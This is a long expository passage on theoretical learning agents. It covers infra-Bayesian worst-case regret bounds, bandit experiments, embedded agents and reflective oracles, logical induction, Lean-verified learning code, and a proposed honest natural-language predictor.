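Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this idea under the name infra-Bayesianism. In their theory a partial belief is a closed convex set of distributions, also called a credal set. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains their limits. Neither condition affects the worst case. For example, the expected reward of a mixture lies between the expected rewards of its parts, so adding mixtures can't lower the minimum. The expectation of a reward f under a set Ψ is the worst one that the set allows:

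E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ.

In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a seeker chooses an action in each of T rounds, observes an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M gives each action a set of distributions over outcomes. It is true if, in every round and after any history, the actual distribution for each action belongs to the set for that action. Within this limit nature may change the distribution as it likes, even in response to what the seeker did earlier. The value of M is the reward per round that the best action guarantees:

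V = max over actions a of min E_μ[reward] over all μ in M(a).

The regret is TV minus the seeker's expected total reward in the worst environment in which M is true. In one of their examples, a household robot might have good probabilities for its own movements but only a set of distributions for what people will do. It would have low regret if it did about as well as a robot that knew the true set from the start and planned for the worst case.

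Comparing the seeker with the best action in hindsight would be a more demanding standard. But when each round is an episode of many steps, this kind of regret can grow exponentially with the episode's length.

The seeker also needs forecasts that are consistent with whichever partial hypothesis is true. For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy produce them with a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the forecast when it lies outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the forecasts kept violating a true hypothesis, its bettor would win reliably and eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the forecasts' total error relative to a true hypothesis, measured by a squared distance between distributions, is at most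 ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For 5,832 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 14, regardless of the number of rounds. An additional bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate the rewards.

The seeker must forecast well and also choose actions that earn rewards or help it tell the hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient for how much reward a seeker may have to give up while hypotheses still agree with its forecasts to within ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and accurate forecasting is possible, then their algorithm's regret grows at a rate of Tᵖ for some p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

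In one application, each round is an episode of H steps in a world with S states and A actions. The regret after T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The theorems assume that the seeker knows the reward function and has a true hypothesis in its class. The set for each action also stays the same from round to round, so no mistake can permanently lower the available value. The theorems don't cover a single box in which the first key press is final.

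### Testing worst-case agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small program of this kind. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent keeps a record of the reward it would have expected in them, which it would not do if it applied Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The worst case for a whole plan depends on every outcome, so an agent that discarded some of them might abandon a plan it had good reason to make. If the set contains a single distribution, the update rule reduces to Bayes' rule, and in this case the program behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

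One experiment used a slot machine with two arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Either probability may change before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per pull and never more than 0.3 below that of the better arm. An agent that always pulls the first arm could fall short by 0.5. The comparison agents were Bayesians certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. This is a weak test, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed pairs would also choose the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

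In another experiment, the two arms pay out with fixed probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, pulling the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky, so it prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. The table gives results for the greedy Bayesian, which always chooses the arm with the highest expected reward.

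| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior for "risky" | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior for "risky" | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior for "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Another Bayesian agent used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. With the misleading prior, this agent did hardly any better. Its catastrophe rate was 64.5% and its median regret was 595.2.

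Judging by the figures, each run had 100 pulls, and pulling the trapped arm lost 9.6 points on average. The better arm gains only 0.4 points per pull in a safe world, so a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better should avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The Bayesian agent therefore failed because its prior on a risky world was wrong and very low. A moderately cautious prior would also have protected it at first, though the infra-Bayesian agent did not need anyone to choose such a prior.

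The program also handled Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides whether to fill a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent correctly took only that box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. However, the agent had nothing to learn, because the designers had given it the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The last two rows of the table illustrate the usual objection to worst-case choice. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm almost every time, and its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian. In the experiment with changing probabilities, it would also have stayed with the second arm however often the first paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout, but most slot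 machines don't have such an adversary.

Appel and Kosoy's better reply is that several partial hypotheses can be true at once. An algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in its class must earn at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. For example, if we add the hypothesis that the first arm pays out with probability at least 0.6 on every pull, and it is true, a low-regret algorithm must eventually average at least about 0.6 per pull. The agent in the experiment couldn't learn this because its only hypothesis allowed every pair of probabilities in the two ranges.

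This shows that worst-case choice doesn't always make a seeker timid in the long run. But the seeker benefits from a friendly world only if its class contains a hypothesis that describes the friendly part, and it may lose a lot while learning. The two papers also measure regret differently. Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with one that knows the true world, and their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of pulls. By Appel and Kosoy's definition, the agent that always pulls the second arm has no positive regret, because its hypothesis guarantees only 0.4 per pull.

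### The cost of computing a cautious choice

Appel and Kosoy don't try to make their algorithm fast. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a class of problems in which a seeker can be both fast and reliable. Each action is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another. The balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both action and outcome. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the action to the average outcome. The equations usually leave many averages possible, and nature may choose any of them. The class excludes equations whose solutions barely touch the edge of the outcome ball.

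The seeker maintains a region of average outcomes that it considers possible so far. In the simpler version of the algorithm, it picks the action with the best worst case within that region and repeats it for a block of rounds. If the block's average outcome falls outside the region, the seeker enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a few. If the average falls inside, the seeker has earned about as much as it aimed for. It may never learn about outcomes that nature could choose but doesn't, but this doesn't reduce its reward.

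With fixed blocks, the regret grows as the two-thirds power of T. Another version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are clearly surprising, which reduces the growth to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper credits this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. No algorithm can do better than √T, because ordinary linear problems without partial hypotheses are a special case and have that lower bound. The running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem.

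Two small changes each make the problem NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. One is to let the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball. The other is to let the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In both cases, finding the best action is hard even when the seeker knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

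### The partial hypothesis must be true

Kosoy and Pathak present this approach as an alternative to guarantees that compare a seeker with a pool of methods and assume nothing about the world. Such guarantees work well for prediction but usually can't be obtained when the seeker's actions affect what happens next. However, the approach still assumes that the class contains at least one true partial hypothesis. If a single even-numbered bit is 1, the hypothesis that all even-numbered bits are 0 is false, and a regret bound for a class containing only that hypothesis no longer applies.

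Defenders can answer that a partial hypothesis is much more likely to be true than a complete one, and that a designer can weaken it further. Suppose the hypothesis is that at most one even bit in every hundred pairs is a 1. A seeker that guesses 0 on every even bit and passes on the others is then guaranteed 98 points per hundred pairs instead of 100. Allowing ten exceptions lowers the guarantee to 80 points, and allowing fifty lowers it to zero. A designer can ensure that the class contains a true hypothesis by adding one that allows every sequence, but the best guarantee under that hypothesis is also zero points.

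## Seekers that are part of the world they study

Most of the proofs so far place the seeker outside its world. It receives observations from the world, but nothing in the world can read or change its beliefs, and it can work out what each hypothesis predicts. Neither McCarthy's Life-world physicist nor a human has these advantages. A seeker inside its world can't store a complete description of that world, its predictions can change what happens, and it doesn't know all the consequences of its own beliefs.

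Suppose a wire connects the seeker to the lamp, which comes on exactly when the seeker gives "on" a probability below one half. Like the predictors in Putnam's argument, the seeker then loses at least one bit at every reading. The regret bound for exponential weights still holds, but it means much less. If the seeker starts by giving "on" a high probability, the lamp stays off and the method "always off" earns a perfect record, but the lamp comes on as soon as the seeker follows that method.

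### A seeker smaller than its world

A seeker with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible memory states. A world made up of those m bits and one more has 2ᵐ⁺¹ states, so the seeker can't have a different memory state for each. It may still be able to store the world's laws. The Life rule, for example, is the same length for a grid of any size. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe only part of a world, are one response to this memory limit.

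In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formally describe a seeker that is part of its environment. The environment can run any program, and every part of it changes by the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent is a finite automaton that the environment simulates in some of its cells, with separate cells for input, output and internal state. They prove that the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent, separate from a partly observable world, if everything outside that could affect its internal state over some fixed number of steps passes through the input cells. They also prove that, because the agent's internal state is finite, there are always some patterns of input and output that it can't produce.

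Their other theorems concern a quantity they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. An agent's interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero on interactivity, because its future is simple. One that behaves randomly also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. An agent that keeps repeating a random block of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000 once it has completed the block. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity sets upper and lower bounds on its maximum interactivity.

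They also prove that an agent trying to maximise a practical version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The definition of that version makes this result less surprising. It takes the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent and subtracts the errors of the agent that keeps learning, so an agent that stops learning scores zero. They also claim that interactivity measures the capability for continual adaptation, but they describe this thesis as speculative.

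A high score doesn't require true beliefs about anything outside the agent either. In the experiments, the agents observed only their own actions. Deep networks without nonlinear units sustained their interactivity by producing shifting waves of actions, while networks with a common kind of nonlinear unit failed to do so.

### When two predictors model each other

Another seeker may be the hardest part of a seeker's world to model. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, a game in which both choose heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins a round if their choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each starts with probability 1/2 that the other always plays heads and probability 1/2 that the other always plays tails.

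After one round, each player is certain of the other's strategy. Alice's best response is to repeat Bob's first choice forever, and Bob's is to play the opposite of Alice's first choice forever. Neither player's hypotheses include the other's rule. If the first choices matched, Bob switches in the second round, which contradicts both of Alice's hypotheses. If they differed, Alice switches, which contradicts both of Bob's.

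In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer identified the condition that fails here, which is that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that the beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. They proved that when the condition holds in an infinitely repeated game, players who choose best responses to their beliefs learn to predict one another. Their play also comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class, so that every player can be among the possibilities the others consider.

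Some small classes meet the condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If Alice expects Bob to use one of these strategies, her best response is also one of them, whatever her prior. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, can put the best response outside the class.

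Adding a missing strategy to a class may not repair the class. If we add Alice's strategy to Bob's hypotheses, Bob's beliefs change, so his best response may change to one that Alice hasn't considered. Adding that response to her hypotheses may then change her best response too. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe this loop and conclude that a solution has to be a fixed point, a class already rich enough to contain the best responses to beliefs about it.

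The class of all computable strategies isn't rich enough, because a mixture over all of them is not computable, as with Solomonoff induction, and a best response to that mixture generally isn't either. The players also can't each run the other's program to see what it will do. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that player 1 would then simulate player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end.

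### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer by itself. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that can call the same oracle. A query (T, x, p) asks whether machine T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must follow these rules:

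- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, answer 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, answer 0.
- Otherwise, give either answer, at random if necessary.

The last rule applies when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and sometimes when T may run forever without producing an output.

The oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random. Suppose machine T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, T would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always answer 1, making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, T would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always answer 0, making q equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2.

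A player can use the oracle to choose a best response. Suppose Alice's expected rewards from heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1, are V_H and V_T. She asks the oracle whether a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V_H − V_T + 1)/2 does so more than half the time. The oracle returns 1 if heads is better and 0 if tails is better. If the two are equal, the result may be random, but either choice is a best response.

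The oracle also handles machines that sometimes run forever, whose output probabilities can sum to less than one. A program can query the oracle at different values of p, find where the answers switch from 1 to 0, and use that point as the machine's probability of outputting 1, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one. Mixtures of these completed hypotheses belong to the same class. Leike and colleagues use these two facts to prove that the class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle contains every computable strategy and the best responses to suitable priors over the class.

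They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to its answers. The program searches through tables of answers. A table for the first k queries gives the probability of each answer as a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, and a finite check shows whether the table breaks the rules in the first k steps of each machine. If a table passes, the program tries to extend it to one more query, and backtracks if no extension passes. It revises the table for each k only finitely many times, so the estimates converge.

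However, we never know whether the program has made its last revision, so we don't know how far any current estimate is from the final answer. The number of possible tables also grows extremely fast, exceeding 10³⁰ for the first ten queries. A player who has to move now can use only the current estimates, but the convergence theorems cover the strategies that those estimates approach in the limit. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical, though they hope it will suggest practical methods.

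### What players with a shared oracle learn

A player may have to learn the rules of the game as well as the other players' strategies. Leike and colleagues show that a grain of truth isn't enough in this case. In their example, Alice and Bob play matching pennies without knowing it. Alice's prior makes her almost certain that she will never receive another reward if she ever departs from the cycle heads, heads, tails. Bob's prior makes him almost certain of the same penalty if he ever plays tails. Alice wins two thirds of the rounds and Bob wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing strategy while the other kept playing the same way, but both are too afraid of losing all future rewards to try.

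Thompson sampling avoids this trap because the player draws hypotheses at random from the posterior and so occasionally acts on improbable ones. Leike and colleagues prove that, with certain limit-computable strategies of this kind, the probability that a player is within ε of a best response tends to 1 for any ε above zero. This holds in every computable game, including games that are not repeated.

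That theorem measures a player only against what it can still achieve. In the box where the first key press is final, a seeker that has pressed the worse key counts as doing as well as possible from then on. The players also don't have to learn what would have happened if they had acted differently.

Wyeth and colleagues extend this work to players who know they are in a particular repeated game. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players, who don't explore just for the sake of exploring, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care mainly about the next round, they eventually choose heads and tails about equally often. The paper also corrects the 2016 work, which suggested that reflective oracles satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but didn't construct the required class of strategies or give a proof.

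The result seems to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, considered small random changes to the payoffs, which almost always break exact ties between actions. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value, because it influences the players' beliefs when it decides how to complete the probabilities of machines that may run forever.

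All the players have to use the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, since different reflective oracles can give different answers when the rules allow more than one. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is also more reasonable for one seeker predicting itself. They prove that the class contains a strategy that chooses its actions using a model of its own future behaviour.

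### Embedded universal prediction

The players described so far know that other players may be predicting them, but they still treat their own strategy as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a probability distribution over the whole sequence of the seeker's actions and observations. The seeker therefore predicts its own next action as well as its next observation, and updates its beliefs after both.

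This lets a seeker treat its own action as evidence about other agents. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Under causal decision theory, the seeker chooses an action based on what it would cause. Defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does, so the seeker defects. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses based on what the action would be evidence for. If it is certain that its copy will do the same as it does, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on evidential reasoning, and they defend it as rational for seekers of this kind with a philosophical argument, not a theorem.

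Their basic theorem is that if the seeker's mixture contains a grain of truth about the actual universe, including the seeker itself, then the seeker's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This follows from the Blackwell-Dubins theorem mentioned earlier. They also prove that if several such seekers plan further and further ahead with ever smaller errors, their play comes close to a "subjective equilibrium", so each seeker does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs.

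The qualifier "subjective" matters because the theorem guarantees accurate predictions only along the history that actually occurs. A seeker that always cooperates with its copy may never test its belief that the copy would have defected if the seeker had defected. An additional assumption about actions the seeker doesn't take would give a similar result for seekers that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. But nobody has proved that this assumption holds for general classes, and the paper shows that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

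To satisfy the condition of the basic theorem, Meulemans and colleagues need a class that contains all computable universes and universes with seekers that hold beliefs about that class. They obtain one such class from reflective oracles and another from a new oracle, which they report proving exists. The new oracle answers questions about the mixture itself, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than p. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not reassign the probability that a machine runs forever. With the new oracle, however, every seeker has to use the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, because it may call the oracle only a limited number of times per action.

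They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always makes the seeker's own strategy informative about its environment, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description. They only propose that these agents could set a "gold standard" for learning among several agents, and neither oracle is computable.

### Logical induction

An oracle gives a seeker answers that the seeker could not have worked out for itself. An actual seeker has to do its own mathematics and often has to act before finishing a calculation. As we saw earlier, if a seeker's probabilities had to respect every logical consequence of its axioms, it would have to know every theorem before its first observation. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, proposed a weaker standard and gave an algorithm that meets it.

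The seeker's beliefs are prices in an imaginary market. Each day, the seeker sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 90 cents means the seeker is 90% confident that it is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists everything that follows from the axioms.

A trader has a rule for each day that determines how many shares it buys or sells at any given prices. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, and a program must be able to compute the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. We value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth and falsity to sentences that is logically consistent with what the prover has listed so far, where consistency concerns only words such as "and" and "not". A trader exploits the seeker's prices if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed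 amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The seeker satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits its prices.

Consider the box in which key *a* cycles through three states and only state 3 lights the lamp. Let statement n be that the lamp is off after 10 to the power 10ⁿ presses of *a*. Every power of ten leaves remainder 1 when divided by three, so the box ends in state 2 and every statement is true. Suppose the prover confirms each statement by counting presses one at a time. It needs about ten billion steps for statement 1 and about 10¹⁰⁰ for statement 2. Yet the price of statement n on day n must approach one dollar as n grows, even though the prover confirms statement n only long after day n.

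If that price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait until the prover confirms the statement, collect a dollar and repeat. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk and would gain at least ten cents each time, so its gains would grow without limit. A smoothed version of this strategy counts as a trader, so the criterion rules out such prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly enough.

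The algorithm that produces the prices works as follows.

1. List all the efficient traders as trader 1, trader 2 and so on.
2. For each trader k and each whole number b, open an account with a budget of b dollars, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine all the accounts into one large trader, giving trader k's account with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can never lose more than 2 dollars.
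4. On day n, find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever sentences are true.

Suitable prices always exist. Suppose we raise the price of every sentence the combined trader wants to buy and lower the price of every sentence it wants to sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost a dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches for rational prices that are close enough.

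The combined trader therefore gains at most one dollar. If trader k exploited the market while risking at most b dollars, its account would grow without limit, and so would the combined trader's gains. This contradicts the one-dollar bound, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

Logical induction also handles the lamp that comes on exactly when the seeker gives "on" a probability below one half. Let sentence n be the claim that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of sentence n on day n tends to 50 cents. Tiny differences in the price still determine whether each sentence is true, but no trader can exploit them, because a trader's orders must change continuously as the price passes 50 cents. This continuity requirement serves the same purpose as random answers do for a reflective oracle.

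The main practical weakness is speed. The proof shows only that trader k with budget b can gain no more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the trader who buys underpriced statements is number 100 on the list and has a budget of one dollar. The bound allows it more than 10³¹ gains of ten cents each. Better bounds may exist for particular sequences, but no program could calculate a general one. The price of each sentence converges, and the limits are probabilities that respect all the consequences of the axioms. If a program could calculate how long to wait for any desired accuracy, it could calculate those limits. The argument from Gödel's work rules this out when the axioms include ordinary arithmetic.

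Each day's prices also take a great deal of computation. With only 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ combinations to search. The algorithm shows that a computable seeker can meet the criterion, but nobody could use it as written.

The criterion doesn't by itself lead to true beliefs about a physical world either, because no theorem of arithmetic determines whether a particular lamp is on. The designer can add the seeker's observations to the prover's list, and traders can then profit from patterns in them. But the seeker's prices will still be the same in worlds that look the same to it. And if the seeker presses *a* in the box where the first press is final, no bet on *b* ever pays out, so no trader can exploit a wrong price for *b*.

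## From the specification to the program that runs

Nobody can run the logical induction algorithm as written, so anyone who wants its benefits has to run a substitute and prove that it shares them. Most theorems about seekers leave a similar gap, because they describe an ideal method and the user has a program. Between the two there may be a computable approximation, source code and a network that has to be trained. A guarantee for one of these applies to the next only if somebody bounds the difference between them.

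### Where a guarantee can get lost

The seeker that mixes the 5,832 diagrams of the sealed box has a total log loss at most 8.67 nats above the true diagram's, however long it runs. Suppose an approximation saves time but gives each actual reading a probability 1% lower than the ideal seeker would. It loses an extra 0.01 nats per reading, or about 100 nats over 10,000 readings. Small extra losses can add up without limit, so to keep a fixed bound, the designer has to prove that their sum is finite.

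The approximation also has to finish. A seeker searching for the shortest program that prints the data so far can get stuck on a candidate that runs forever. A time limit on each candidate prevents this, but the seeker may then reject the true program for being slow, and the original proof no longer applies.

Next, the designer must prove that, for every permitted input, the source code computes what the algorithm specifies. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) gives the example of a hand-derived formula that contains σ² − μ² where it should contain σ² + μ². The program still runs, and its designer may blame the disappointing results on noisy data. A test that used only μ = 0 would not reveal the error.

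Correct code can still fail because computers round numbers. After sixty black ravens, the ornithologist's probability for "every raven is black" is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 as a standard 64-bit number. If her program computes the probability of the coin hypothesis as one minus this number, it gets zero. When the next raven is white, Bayes' rule should make her certain of the coin hypothesis. But the program already has zero for that hypothesis, and the white raven reduces the other to zero, so it divides zero by zero.

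Random number generators cause similar trouble. Some simple generators compute each number from the previous one by multiplying, adding and keeping a fixed number of the lowest binary digits. In common versions, the lowest digit strictly alternates between 0 and 1. A seeker that uses this digit to choose keys will press a, b, a, b forever. If the lamp lights only after two a's in a row, and b returns the box to its starting state, this seeker will never see the lamp on. With truly random choices, the lamp would light after six presses on average.

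If the seeker is a trained network, the designer also has to show that training gets close enough to the best hypothesis. With 11,176 examples, the diagram with the fewest errors on the sample probably has a true error at most 5 percentage points above the lowest in the class. If the optimisation stops early, at a diagram whose sample error is 10 points above the minimum, the guarantee weakens from 5 points to 15. The designer of a large network usually doesn't know the minimum sample error, and so can't calculate how much the guarantee has weakened.

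### What proof checkers have verified

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) uses Lean to prove a PAC bound for a learner that works like the earlier storm forecaster. In the paper's example, patients have a disease exactly when a protein level is at or below an unknown threshold, and the learner estimates the threshold as the highest level among the sick patients in its data.

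Their work drew attention to a mistake in two of the three textbooks they followed. The textbook argument relies on an interval just below the threshold that contains exactly a share ε of all patients, but such an interval may not exist. Suppose half of all patients have level 0, half have level 1, and the threshold is 0.5. Every interval that ends at the threshold contains either half the patients or none, so no such interval contains exactly a quarter. The earlier argument that 90 days are enough for storm forecasts made the same assumption.

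To repair the proof, we take the shortest interval that ends at the threshold and contains at least a share ε of patients. Each sampled patient then has at least an ε chance of falling in the interval. Once one does, the learner's error is at most ε, because the interval without its left endpoint contains at most a share ε of patients. The third textbook defines the interval correctly but calls its properties "not hard to see", although proving them was the hardest part of the formalisation.

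The theorem as printed in the paper contains a small error. It requires n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1 examples, which allows n = 89 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But with 89 examples the chance of failure can be 0.95⁸⁹, or 1.04%, which is above the 1% limit, so 90 are needed. The "− 1" probably comes from the Lean code, where a vector with index n holds n + 1 examples. If so, the checked theorem is correct, and the error arose when people translated it back into ordinary notation, a step that no checker verifies.

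The theorem assumes that every label is correct and that past and future patients are independent draws from one distribution. The learner also uses exact real numbers, and Tassarotti and colleagues note that its operations are not computable. They therefore verified an ideal method, not a program that a clinic could run.

Selsam and colleagues verified the source code of Certigrad, a system that trains models that include random steps. Training uses the gradient, the rate at which the average loss changes with each parameter. When a model includes random steps, a program can usually only estimate the gradient from samples. They proved in Lean that Certigrad's estimates are unbiased (equal to the true gradient on average) if the model meets certain conditions, such as the existence of the relevant gradients and integrals. They began with a program that returned zero and used each failed step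 of the proof to work out what the program had to compute. Later, the proof exposed two errors in a short piece of code for speeding up the program.

The proof uses standard facts about real numbers, integrals and gradients as axioms, and a single false axiom can make every proof worthless. For example, x/x = 1 without the condition that x is not zero lets us prove that 0 = 1. The proof also assumes that the samplers for basic distributions are correct. The running program replaces exact numbers with rounded ones and uses an outside library for matrix calculations, and the proof covers neither.

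In a test on images of handwritten digits, Certigrad learned as well as the widely used system TensorFlow and took 7% longer per pass through the data. But unbiased gradients don't guarantee that training will produce a good model, or that the model will do well on new data.

More recent work has formalised bounds that apply to many kinds of learner. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) concerns a measure of how easily a class fits random noise. To calculate it, we toss a fair coin to give each of m examples a plus or minus sign, add up a hypothesis's losses with those signs, and divide by m. The complexity R is the average, over all samples and coin tosses, of the highest score in the class. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a class with one hypothesis has R = 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of losses has R = 1/2. In the usual form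 of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis's true average loss exceeds its average on the sample by at most

2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

*AI4SLT* (2026) continues this work by formalising empirical process theory, which studies how far sample averages can differ from true averages across a whole class of functions.

This kind of bound covers every hypothesis at once, so it still holds if training stops early. However, it requires independent examples from one distribution, and it doesn't show whether training has missed a much better hypothesis.

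### A predictor of natural-language statements

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to specify a seeker with a far larger class of worlds. Their Scientist AI Predictor would take a statement in ordinary language, such as a claim about rain in Montreal on a certain day in 2030, and return the probability that it is true.

The paper defines the basic objects fairly completely. Each statement is a true-or-false variable. The hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that determine each variable from other variables and random noise. A prior gives every causal model a positive probability, and conditioning on a fixed dataset turns the prior into a posterior. The Predictor's belief in a statement is the number it outputs for that statement, which should be close to the statement's posterior probability.

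The link between the world and the Predictor is much less complete, because Bengio and colleagues give only requirements, and no algorithm, for turning source texts into dataset records. Every record must be either a factual observation, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a report that a named source said something. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not record the claim itself as a fact.

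This omission affects what the Predictor will believe. Suppose a hospital file gives a patient's temperature as 39 degrees. If the program records this as a measurement, the Predictor gives that temperature probability 1, and no later evidence can lower it. If the program records only that a nurse wrote down 39 degrees, the Predictor can still allow for the nurse having misread the thermometer. The two choices lead to different posteriors, and the theorems apply to both.

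The case for accuracy depends on how the Predictor learns from reports. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, the training procedure must consider "X is true" as part of the explanation for the claim. Suppose X has a prior probability of 50%, and a source would assert it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If three sources assert X independently, the odds in its favour rise to (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only about 2.7 to 1. The Predictor therefore needs a good causal model of its sources.

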